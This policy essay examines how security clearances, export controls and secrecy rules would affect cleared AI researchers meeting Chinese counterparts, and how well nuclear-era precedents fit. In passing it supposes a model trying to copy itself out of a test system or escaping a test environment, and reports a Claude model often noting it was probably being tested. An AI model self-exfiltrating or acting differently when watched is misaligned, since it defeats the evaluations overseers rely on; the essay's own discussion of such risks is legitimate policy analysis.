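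The US government has tried to control how some AI models are used without owning them. In February 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, clashed with Anthropic because the company refused to let its models support mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department threatened to use the 1950 Defense Production Act to change the company's terms, and then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, describes the dispute as the start of a longer struggle over how much influence the government could have.

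On 12 June the Commerce Department went further and ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. An American company had told officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic could not quickly block only foreigners, so it took the models offline for everyone, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, DW reported.

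The order was hasty even for an emergency measure. Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed it and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). In early August the administration reportedly completed a framework for government access to new models but did not publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that companies cannot really refuse to take part, although the government calls the framework voluntary.

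The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the United States is not close to a formal takeover. It predicts that the state will extend its control in stages, first through tests and reports, then by deciding who can use certain models, and later by moving some development into secure facilities. It considers a takeover likely only after a crisis, such as a Chinese breakthrough or a training run that officials discovered too late. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill mentions "potential nationalization", but the article interprets this as contingency planning.

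If the Cairo Review is right, many AI researchers could get security clearances while working for private companies. This would not be unusual, since private contractors employ most of the staff at Los Alamos and Livermore.

### What a clearance would require

The main American rules on travel and foreign contacts are in Security Executive Agent Directive 3 (SEAD 3, 2017), part of the clearance policy set by the director of national intelligence. They cover consultants, contractors and grant recipients as well as government employees. The rules began to apply to contractors in February 2021, according to *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting* from DCSA, the Pentagon agency that oversees cleared companies. More than a million cleared employees worked at 12,000 sites at the time, so adding a few thousand AI researchers would not strain the system.

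Cleared people must submit an itinerary for private trips abroad and usually wait for approval. They list the foreign governments, companies and citizens they plan to meet, and explain why. After the trip they report unplanned contacts and anything suspicious. Each agency sets its own rules for official trips.

An agency can refuse a private trip if it would create an unacceptable risk to the traveller or to classified information. This test is narrower than the Atomic Energy Commission's in the 1950s, when a scientist had to show that the United States would benefit, so a professor would not have to prove that a safety dialogue was useful. But agencies can add requirements, and an official who thought travel to China too risky could refuse nearly every trip there.

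Directive 3 requires cleared people to report continuing friendships with foreign nationals that involve "bonds of affection" or personal obligation. They must also report any contact with a foreign national that involves an exchange of personal information, which might include swapping private phone numbers. They need not report a chat over coffee at a public conference. Someone who fails to report can lose their clearance. Cleared people must also tell their agency about colleagues who seem unwilling to follow the rules or whose behaviour raises doubts about their eligibility for clearance.

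These reporting duties would burden the kind of relationship that made Pugwash work. Millionshchikov's American acquaintances met him repeatedly for years, and a cleared physicist who did that today would have to decide when the friendship had become close enough to report. The government's separate guidelines for granting clearances treat foreign friends and professional associates as a possible concern if they create a heightened risk of pressure or exploitation.

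### Publishing and speaking

Most AI researchers in private companies already need permission to publish. Their employers' rules rest mainly on contracts and trade secret law, and a chief executive can relax them quickly. But a company or laboratory needs the government's authority to release classified information, and someone who discloses it without that authority can go to prison.

If a private company's AI researchers joined a government project, officials could classify much of their work under Executive Order 13526, which governs most US classification. The order covers only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls, and it forbids officials to classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. The law on Restricted Data reaches further, but AI has no equivalent, and Congress would probably have to create one before officials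 could treat private AI research the same way.

The nondisclosure agreement that all cleared people sign lasts for life. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence also sign one that requires them to submit any writing that might contain such information for government review before they show it to an outsider. The government promises an answer within 30 working days. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about Vietnam without submitting it, and in 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his earnings from it, even though the case did not depend on any classified information in the book.

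Thirty working days is about six weeks, but IDAIS participants agree on a joint statement within days. A cleared scientist could get permission for a prepared talk, but not easily for a paragraph proposed on the last evening. The organisers could circulate a draft two months earlier, but the scientists would then have less to decide when they met.

### Export controls

Some unclassified information can still be illegal to share. American export controls cover certain technology as well as goods, and they treat showing that technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The controls do not cover published information or most basic research that scientists intend to publish. A researcher in Shanghai could therefore discuss a paper that anyone can download. Unpublished details are harder to share, because speaking at an invitation-only meeting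 does not count as publishing them.

Until 2026 the controls had little effect on access to finished AI models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had issued three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over such access, which implies that at least some legislators thought it had none. The Anthropic order depended on the department having that power. An American customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its authority.

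Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* adds that the department had regularly sent private letters like this about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers. A letter that covered every foreigner in the world was new. The government has since lifted the restrictions, but this did not establish that they were unlawful, and officials might use the same method again.

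### The British rules

Some British AI researchers are already civil servants. They work at the AI Security Institute, a part of a government department that tests advanced models, and some posts there require security clearance. The institute does not build frontier models, so its staff are more like government inspectors than weapons designers.

The Civil Service Management Code requires officials to get approval before making any public statement that discloses official information or draws on their experience at work. A test engineer who wanted to tell a Chinese audience what usually goes wrong in an evaluation would therefore need permission, even if every example came from a published report.

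The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for civil servants and government contractors to make damaging disclosures about subjects such as defence and international relations. Intelligence staff can break the law by disclosing any information about their work, and they cannot argue in their defence that the disclosure was in the public interest. The National Security Act 2023 sets a maximum sentence of life imprisonment for disclosing protected information to help a foreign power against British interests. Researchers at an ordinary safety meeting would be unlikely to commit that offence, but a cautious legal department might still raise it.

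British export law mainly controls technology that leaves the country, with exceptions for weapons of mass destruction. It has no general equivalent of the American rule on sharing technology with foreign nationals inside the country, so a foreign researcher in London could work without a licence on some technology that would require one in San Francisco.

### When Congress restricts contact

Even someone with every necessary permission could be subject to a ban on their whole agency. The best-known example is the Wolf Amendment, which Congressman Frank Wolf added to a spending law in 2011 and Congress has repeatedly renewed. It bars NASA and the White House science office from using their funds to co-operate bilaterally with China or Chinese-owned companies.

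The agencies can go ahead with an activity despite the ban if they certify that it carries no risk of transferring technology or information with security implications, and that it will not involve Chinese officials whom the United States holds responsible for human rights abuses. They must consult the FBI and notify Congress 30 days ahead. The ban applies to dealings between two countries, so meetings of many countries generally fall outside it.

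The Wolf Amendment has discouraged more contact than it prohibits. In 2013 organisers turned away Chinese scientists, including some who worked at American universities, from a conference on distant planets at a NASA centre in California. Several American astronomers withdrew in protest. Wolf then complained that NASA had misread his law, which restricted dealings with the Chinese government and its companies rather than with every Chinese person. NASA reversed the decision. Its officials had probably excluded more people than the law required because that seemed safer.

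NASA has sometimes managed to use the exception. It exchanged orbital data with China to keep their Mars spacecraft from colliding, and in 2023 it told American researchers they could apply to study lunar rock from a Chinese mission. The institutions China selected in 2025 included two American universities. These contacts were useful, but each dealt with a specific need that NASA could explain to Congress. A week of open-ended conversation about dangerous AI would be much harder to certify as posing no risk.

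If Congress applied similar language to a state-run AI laboratory, its staff might be able to attend multinational meetings like IDAIS, but not a two-country series like the one between Brookings and Tsinghua. Such a rule would push contact from small meetings like the Study Group towards larger ones.

The US–China science agreement would offer little help. The two governments first signed it in 1979, let it lapse during talks in 2024, and then extended it for five years that December. McKenzie (2024) reports in *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* that it now covers only basic research and excludes the development of critical and emerging technologies. The US government's list of those technologies includes AI.

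CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* notes that earlier versions of the agreement also encouraged co-operation among universities and students, while the new one covers only work between the governments. A state-run AI laboratory would therefore be eligible as an institution, but its subject would be outside the agreement's scope. Its staff might argue that measuring deception in models is basic research and does not help anyone develop them. Officials could reasonably disagree, because many safety methods also make models more useful.

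The United States obtained a clause that protects people taking part in activities under the agreement from arbitrary detention and exit bans, which stop people from leaving a country. A cleared AI researcher at a private meeting in Shanghai probably could not rely on the clause, although they would have more reason than most travellers to worry about being questioned.

The agreement still has some practical value. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* lists about 30 agency-level protocols and 40 further agreements under it, in fields from health to nuclear safety. Chinese state media also present it as a sign that contact continues. CGTN (2026) described scientific relations as continuing but more selective, and mentioned dialogues for young people on AI, which are very different from experts on frontier models comparing test results.

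### Three invitations to Shanghai

Suppose the US government put a secret AI project under the Energy Department, and three of its scientists received invitations to a closed safety meeting in Shanghai. The first is a full-time federal employee. The second works for a company that runs a laboratory for the department, as most Los Alamos scientists do. The third is a university professor who advises the project a few days a month. All three hold security clearances. Chinese officials will join on the second day, and the organisers hope for a joint statement.

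The U.S. Department of Energy's order *Official Travel* (August 2026) would cover the federal and laboratory employees if they went as part of their work. It does not name China, but it has special rules for a "foreign country of risk", and the department has long counted China as one.

| | Federal employee | Laboratory employee | Part-time adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A senior department official or their delegate | The laboratory, though the department can object within five working days | The agency that sponsors the clearance |
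| What they submit | A request 30 days ahead, with the agenda and slides | The same | An itinerary and a list of planned Chinese contacts |
| US embassy's consent | Required | Required | Not normally required for a private trip |
| Passport | Official | Usually an ordinary one | Ordinary |
| Security briefings | Before and after, as counterintelligence staff decide | The same, even for colleagues without a clearance | Before, if the agency requires one |

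A **federal employee** faces the most requirements. Someone must check the meeting's subject against the department's list of restricted areas of science and technology. A secret AI project would be an obvious candidate for that list. If the topic is restricted, the employee needs an exemption from an under secretary before starting the travel request. A late change to the agenda can require new approval. If the organisers offer to pay for the flight, the department's lawyers must review the offer.

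An employee who took a week's leave and went as a private person would probably still run into trouble. The order counts a trip as official if the traveller discusses work on the government's behalf, even when somebody else pays. A federal AI researcher who talked about AI safety in front of Chinese officials would struggle to convince their department that this had nothing to do with the job. Even if the department agreed, Directive 3 would still require approval for the private trip.

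The **laboratory employee** may get an answer more easily because the laboratory can approve the trip itself. Its managers have some reason to value foreign contacts, as Hecker did when he ran Los Alamos. But they also have reason to be careful, because the department can take away the power to approve travel if the laboratory breaks the rules. They must consult export licensing officials where necessary.

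A professor who is a **part-time adviser** to the department has the simplest paperwork. The travel order probably does not apply if a university or the organisers pay and the professor is not acting for the department. The order also exempts people whose only tie to the department is a grant. The professor must still follow Directive 3 and list the Chinese scientists and officials on the programme. If an official from an unexpected ministry comes to dinner, the professor must include that in the report afterwards.

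In the meeting, all three could discuss published papers and general ideas about regulation, but none could reveal a classified capability, describe a secret test or confirm a newspaper story about one. Directive 3 defines unauthorised disclosure to include confirming or acknowledging classified information, so even a careless nod can count.

Suppose a Chinese participant asks whether an American model has ever tried to copy itself out of a test system, and a classified experiment found that one had. The federal employee and the laboratory employee would have to decline to answer. The professor may know of a published experiment with the same result and could describe it. But if the professor has also seen the classified result, saying "I think the largest models do this too" could reveal it. The professor would have lost the freedom that let Rotblat publish his deductions about the 1954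 bomb.

An experienced participant would decline every question about unpublished tests, including those with harmless answers, because refusing only some would hint at which answers were sensitive. This protects secrets but makes the conversation frustrating, especially when the Chinese participants have instructions of their own.

The three would face different constraints on signing the joint statement. Federal ethics rules stop employees from using their official titles in a way that suggests the government endorses their private views. IDAIS usually lists signatories with their institutions, and a name from a secret federal AI project would attract far more attention than one from Berkeley. The federal employee would probably need explicit permission to sign, and the laboratory employee would need the laboratory's agreement. The professor could sign with only a university title, which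 would be accurate but would omit the government connection, which might interest Chinese readers most.

### Researchers who could not be cleared

Many people who now build American AI systems could not become cleared staff, because the United States normally gives clearances only to citizens. It can grant a foreigner with a rare skill limited access to classified information when there is a strong reason, but not to the most secret material.

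Clearance requirements could affect many researchers. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, examined authors at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that, among the top researchers working at American institutions, about 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. The figure does not measure how many would be ineligible, because some of the Chinese graduates have since become American citizens and can receive clearances, although close relatives in China would bring extra questions.

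In June, an export order briefly put Anthropic's foreign employees in a similar position. Even those working in the United States could not lawfully use the company's most advanced models without a licence. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted them for Mythos 5, but its letter did not mention Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown. A clearance requirement would also exclude most permanent residents, whom export controls usually treat like citizens. The exemption came within two weeks of the order, which suggests that officials recognised the harm in excluding foreign staff.

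A state-run project could respond by speeding up citizenship, keeping some research unclassified, or making exceptions for certain people. The Manhattan Project made an exception for Rotblat, who was still a Polish citizen when he worked at Los Alamos. But the wartime government was dealing with a few dozen famous refugees and an official British team, not a large share of an industry.

The people who lost access could include many of the best participants for meetings with China. They speak the language, have former classmates in Chinese laboratories and can tell when a translation is wrong. They would be free to travel after leaving, though American officials might worry about what they remembered. Some would probably move to China or Europe. Unlike the Manhattan Project veterans at Pugwash, researchers excluded at the beginning would know only what the companies had done before the government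 became involved.

Suspicion can also affect people who do qualify. CSIS notes that joint American and Chinese publications fell after 2018, when the Justice Department began its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. It cites studies suggesting that investigations, particularly of scientists of Chinese origin, reduced American scientific output. Other tensions and the pandemic also disrupted joint work, so the campaign cannot explain the whole decline. Wen Ho Lee's case at Los Alamos had already given Chinese American scientists reason to fear that a security inquiry could go badly wrong.

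### More authority or less freedom

Supporters of official contact can argue that cleared researchers would make better participants than today's professors. They would know what the newest models can do and which safety methods have failed. Officials at home would listen to them, as Kennedy listened to Wiesner. Chinese scientists would also expect their remarks to reach Washington, the same advantage Weisskopf saw in talking to Soviet delegates.

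Some technical work would need people with clearances. If the two governments agreed to compare methods for testing dangerous models, the staff who ran those models would have to take part. But as with the joint test measurements of 1988, their access would come from an agreement between the governments, not just from their clearances.

The opposing argument is that governments would get more knowledgeable participants who could say less. A professor with no clearance can speculate freely about a secret American model, and may guess correctly, whereas a government researcher would know the answer and have to keep quiet. Chinese participants might also treat every friendly remark as a message from Washington, or every question as an attempt to collect intelligence. They would have some reason for suspicion, since counterintelligence staff could question the Americans when they got home.

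The Cairo Review warns that if American companies present powerful AI both as a security threat and as a way to stay ahead of China, Beijing may conclude that the companies are part of a national security project. Formal state control would make that conclusion hard to dispute. China could then put its own laboratories under closer control, which would leave fewer people on either side able to meet informally.

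Clearances would do less damage to the private dialogues, which few Western company researchers attend now, than to the larger conferences and published research through which company scientists and Chinese academics currently learn from each other. If a state-run laboratory stopped publishing its safety work, even professors who could still visit Shanghai would have less to discuss with their Chinese colleagues.

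A government that wanted the contacts could avoid some of this by appointing university scientists as part-time advisers, letting them travel privately and declassifying selected test results before each meeting. The American government did each of these things during the Cold War, though not always at the same time. But it would have to be willing to defend the conversations in Congress, and after 1999 American officials would not even put in writing that their laboratories' work with China had been mutually beneficial.

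## How well does the nuclear comparison fit AI?

If Western AI scientists teach Chinese colleagues how to make AI safer, they may also help China build more powerful AI. American officials faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons in the early 1960s, and in at least one case they decided to share what they knew.

### A lock for the other side's bombs

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code from higher command. It protects against thieves and rebellious officers. Each superpower wanted the other to have such locks, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed as many Americans as an authorised one. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for nuclear weapons assigned to NATO.

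The United States also shared basic designs for nuclear weapon locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues explain in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) that this was possible because both governments saw the benefit and the first locks were simple. An American could describe how a lock worked without revealing anything sensitive about the warhead. The United States could still keep the codes secret, as well as the wiring that connected a lock to a particular weapon.

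Brennan's sketch of a lock, which Artsimovich pocketed in 1962, contained about that much. It is unclear whether the sketch or the official information ever influenced a Soviet weapon.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examines when the United States shared nuclear safety techniques with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and when it failed to. Ding found that complexity and trust mattered most. Sharing a complex technique takes much more trust, because scientists from both countries have to work closely together, which may expose secrets.

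Ding's explanation fits the American record with China fairly well. American scientists showed Chinese colleagues how to use alarms and cameras to guard nuclear material, which required no knowledge of bombs. Helping to make Chinese warheads one-point safe would have been much harder, because that depends on how the explosive and the nuclear core are designed. The refusal to help China with electronic locks in the 1980s fits less well, since the Energy Department gave a legal reason. Trust is also hard to separate from the success it is supposed to explain, because scientists who work together successfully usually come to trust each other.

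### Two ways to say too much

Guest and Williams apply a similar test to AI in *Topics for track IIs* (2024), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research organisation. They worry about two kinds of leak. One is proliferation, when a participant passes on knowledge that helps a rival build more capable systems. The other is unintended disclosure, when a participant reveals how capable their own country's systems are.

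Participants can reveal a secret without stating it. If an American mentions that a company has started testing whether its models can help make biological weapons, Chinese listeners may conclude that the newest model can. If the Americans talk mostly about cyberattacks, the Chinese may guess that the Americans have seen something alarming there. Brennan inferred something about Soviet locks in a similar way, from Talensky's vague answer.

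Bucknall and colleagues add two further dangers. Work on AI safety may expose other secrets, such as weak points in a country's power grid. And a partner in a joint project could build a "backdoor", or hidden means of access, into the shared software.

| Subject | Fairly safe to discuss | Details that could reveal or improve capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | What counts as an incident, and whom to tell | What an unreleased model did and how it did it |
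| Evaluation methods | Standards for auditors; tests of whether a model can evade human control | Techniques for getting the best performance out of a model on weapons or hacking tasks |
| Risk thresholds | Which capabilities should trigger extra precautions | Which threshold a developer's newest model has reached |
| Safeguards against misuse | When researchers should hold back dangerous findings | How a particular filter works, or how a company protects its models from theft |
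| Alignment methods | Detecting abnormal behaviour; discouraging models from seeking power | Training methods that also make models more useful |
| Verification of computing use | Ways to confirm how much computing a training run used | Chip designs, their weaknesses and a data centre's security |

This sorting mostly follows two works, one by Guest and Williams and the other by Bucknall and colleagues. Both rely on reasoning rather than records of actual leaks, so their judgements are informed guesses.

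### Subjects that resemble the early locks

A useful incident report is more sensitive than the agreement to share it, even though incident reporting looks like the easiest subject. Two countries can agree on a form and a telephone number without describing any model, but a government that hears that an AI agent has escaped from a test environment will want to know how, and the answer may reveal what the agent can do. Bucknall and colleagues point out that existing incident databases rely on news articles, so a government channel would be most valuable for the incidents that governments and companies most want to hide.

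Risk thresholds are also fairly easy to discuss in general terms. In May 2026, researchers and officials from thirteen countries met in Singapore to update the previous year's list of research priorities. Contributors came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. The resulting report, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), includes well-defined thresholds among the subjects on which competitors may gain from co-operating. But once a company has published its thresholds, any sign that it has moved to stricter precautions shows roughly how capable its latest model is. Guest and Williams note that some of these precautions, such as tighter security around a model, would be hard for outsiders to see unless a participant mentioned them.

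Verifying computing use is harder, but Bucknall and colleagues still consider it a good subject for joint research. Confirming how much computing a company used does not reveal how to train a better model. But inspectors might learn about the chips and the building's security, and a country that helped design the monitoring equipment might build in a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the equipment in the open and paying people to find flaws.

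Livermore learned more from the data from the warhead measurement off Yalta than Cochran's team had expected, which is a reason for caution. Similarly, an AI company might learn more from the power use of a rival's data centre than an inspector would.

### Subjects that reveal more

Evaluations are harder to share, because testers try to bring out a model's dangerous abilities through chosen prompts or extra training. Anyone who learns how to do this for hacking can use the same methods to make a model better at hacking. Guest and Williams therefore prefer to discuss tests of whether a model can escape human control, since a rival has little use for a model that escapes the rival's own control.

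Even these tests can help a rival. Guest and Williams give the example of METR, an American organisation that tests whether AI systems can copy themselves and operate independently. Its methods might also help developers build better AI agents. Bucknall and colleagues give a simpler example, the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved language models' performance on many tasks. Testers use this instruction, and some developers have built it into their products.

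Test results can be sensitive too. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that detailed transcripts may contain hazardous information, and suggests redacting them, restricting who sees them or requiring nondisclosure agreements. Redaction could work between rival countries, but a nondisclosure agreement with a foreign government's laboratory would be almost impossible to enforce.

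Sharing safeguards against misuse raises a different problem, because the two countries disagree about what counts as misuse. China requires generative AI to uphold core socialist values, so a technique for blocking questions about explosives could also help block political criticism. Bengio and colleagues recommend shared filters that keep weapons-related material out of training data. Filtering is promising for models that anyone can download, because it is harder for users to undo than other safeguards. But a complete list of what to remove would also show a weapons maker what to look for.

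Alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend, is probably the hardest subject. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give more answers like the highly rated ones. This makes the model safer and much more useful. Guest and Williams suggest sticking to methods that add little to performance, such as detecting when a model is behaving abnormally, but that would leave out some of the most valuable safety knowledge.

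Locks on bombs have this problem too, though to a lesser degree than alignment does. A lock doesn't make the explosion larger, but a government with reliable locks may feel able to spread its weapons more widely. Hatz describes a study of technology races in which spending on safety sometimes increased overall risk, because it encouraged competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

### Slow treaties and fast models

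The ABM Treaty came eight years after the first official American proposal to give up missile defences. Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that AI models anyone can download are only three to twelve months behind the best closed ones. A treaty that limited particular AI capabilities could be out of date before it was signed.

AI secrets also lose their value faster than nuclear secrets because the field is progressing rapidly. The design of the W-88 warhead was worth stealing for decades, whereas much of what a scientist might reveal about today's best model will probably be widely known in a year or two. This weakens the argument for keeping scientists apart, though not for those officials who think a lead of a few months could be decisive.

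Agreements about procedure would last longer than agreements tied to particular models, because a duty to report an escaped agent, for example, applies whichever model escaped. Personal relationships also last, but they take time to build. Millionshchikov's apparent change of mind on missile defence took most of a year, which is fast for diplomacy, but several generations of AI models could be released in that time.

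### What a rival can see

Like the 1963 test ban, the arms control agreements of the early 1970s did not use inspectors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that governments relied on satellites, seismographs and intelligence because the Soviet Union objected to inspections.

Large AI data centres are also visible from above. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for hidden ones with satellite and infrared images, suppliers' records and inspections of suspicious sites. But a photograph cannot show whether the chips inside are training a dangerous model or recommending videos. Developers can also spread training across many smaller sites, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares to splitting a bank transfer into small payments to stay below the reporting limit.

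Small underground nuclear tests were also hard to identify, so it is easy to exaggerate the contrast with AI. Hatz cites a study by Mauricio Baker, who thinks AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if governments focus on chips and develop the methods early enough.

Baker's approach would help count chips, but it would not show what a model can do. A bomb produces the same seismic waves whether or not anyone is measuring them, while some AI models behave differently when they detect a test. Bengio and colleagues describe an evaluation of a Claude model by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deception. Apollo decided that its results were not reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned, because the model so often wrote that it was probably being tested.

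A state-run AI laboratory would add another difficulty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns against putting AI data centres on military sites, because inspectors there might see unrelated secrets. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that the United States and China tell each other where their major data centres are and what their unreleased systems can do. The locations would be relatively easy to share, like the Soviet list of seismic stations in 1963. But security clearances would be meant to keep the abilities of unreleased systems secret.

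### Public science and private companies

Soviet fusion researchers worked for years without seeing American results, whereas an AI researcher in Beijing can read an American paper the day it appears. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries. Since 2017, China has been the largest foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety, though most American papers on the subject have no foreign co-author.

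Private dialogues add less in AI than Pugwash did in nuclear physics, where scientists had few other chances to meet. They are more useful for discussing what companies do not publish, but employees have commercial reasons not to discuss it.

If governments took over the leading companies and classified their work, AI would become more like nuclear weapons, and special meetings would matter more. But the secrecy might not work very well. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that key ideas would leak even under security as tight as at Los Alamos, leaving rivals close behind.

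### Agreement on the danger and access to leaders

Everyone at Pugwash knew what a nuclear weapon could do to a city. Hatz lists the lack of a similar consensus about AI as one of the main differences between the two fields. However, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese government and company documents and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy.

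The documents were collected in April 2024, before President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety, and about twice as many were Chinese as American. The documents from both countries describe the risks in similar terms, but this doesn't show that either country would give up anything to reduce them.

Scientists also need to have someone in power who listens, as Topchiev and Wiesner did. Nobody seems to have systematically compared the access AI scientists now have to leaders in Washington and Beijing. Chinese officials have met IDAIS participants, but nobody outside the government knows how far up the hierarchy the scientists' arguments got.

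On the American side, former officials and policy researchers often do this work. Three of them visited Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026, about two weeks before Trump met Xi. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) recall discussing the risk that people could lose control of advanced AI. Kelly had served on the National Security Council staff, Beall had directed AI strategy at a Pentagon centre and Elmgren had worked at OpenAI. They concluded that there was a basis for more structured talks, but they had gone to China to argue for such talks and report no Chinese commitment. Such people may have contacts in Washington, but they don't run the newest models. Garwin, by contrast, had both current technical knowledge and access to the White House in the 1960s.

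### How far the precedent goes

Even if AI is unlike a bomb, supporters of the nuclear precedent can argue that experts from hostile countries managed to explain simple protections to each other, check some of each other's claims and stay in touch when official relations were poor. Several AI subjects, especially incident reporting, are simple enough for the same approach. AI scientists also start with more published research in common than nuclear scientists had.

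Some private contacts still continue despite official disputes. In July 2026, Chinese and American experts met at the nuclear security centre outside Beijing. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that helped to host the meeting, writes that strategic competition has derailed official work on nuclear security. It reports "multiple" earlier meetings since 2018 but does not give an exact number (NTI, 2026).

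The precedent's failures can also be useful. Hatz discusses the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it, apparently because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. Kosygin had a similar complaint about limiting only missile defences. China would probably raise the same objection to a limit on computing that left the United States permanently ahead, however good the safety arguments were.

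Critics can answer that the nuclear record covers one technology and mostly one rivalry, and that people remember the meetings that preceded treaties better than those that did not. Even in the best case, the ABM Treaty, the odds that the contacts made a difference are only about even. The subjects that AI scientists can discuss most safely may also matter least. For example, a better method for aligning the newest models might prevent a dangerous training run, but that is the knowledge a government would be most reluctant to share. A shared definition of an incident would be safer to discuss but will not prevent such a run.

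This last objection is the most serious. By Ding's reasoning, rivals can share simple ideas with little trust but need much more to share complex methods. The early locks are therefore a good precedent for sharing incident forms and general thresholds, but a poor one for joint work on alignment, which would be closer to the laboratories' work in Russia after 1992.

### What research on Track II can show

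General research on private diplomacy might seem a way around the small number of nuclear cases. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* draws on published work and on interviews with organisers, participants and policymakers. Founders Pledge is a charity that advises wealthy donors, and it lists several ways a meeting might help:

- Participants correct mistaken beliefs about the other country's abilities or intentions.
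- They work out technical solutions or draft language that diplomats can use later.
- They train experts who may go on to work for their governments.
- They keep a channel open for a crisis or a change of government.

An observer can learn from a dialogue even if the participants aren't honest, by noticing who attends, who defers to whom, and whether the other side treats its safety scientists with respect. Chinese participants often read prepared statements in the formal sessions and speak more freely over dinner or drinks, so Founders Pledge suggests that comfortable hotels may be worth the money.

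Participants also usually brief their governments afterwards, and both sides expect it. An official at a US–China dialogue on AI and biology assumed that someone in the room was collecting information on the Americans, and didn't mind. "It's faster if they write a report and send it directly through their intelligence," the official told the news site DefenseScoop. A cleared scientist's duty to report would therefore depart less from normal practice than it sounds.

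This kind of research can show how a meeting might influence a government, but not how often that happens. Founders Pledge says it is not making a definitive case that the meetings work. It has also helped fund them, including $100,000 for the Brookings AI dialogue, and many of the people it interviewed organise or attend them.

Psychologists have better data on whether contact reduces prejudice, for instance among students who share a room. Founders Pledge cites a review of many such studies, which found an average correlation of about −0.2 between contact and prejudice. This means differences in contact account for only about 4 per cent of the variation in prejudice. Founders Pledge does not rely on this research, because prejudice may not be what divides two governments and because a scientist who changes their mind still has to persuade officials at home.

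Organisers could test part of the theory by asking participants before and after each meeting what they believe about the other country's AI, and by recording which officials the participants brief afterwards. This would show whether anyone had learned something and passed it on, though it would not prove that a meeting changed a policy.
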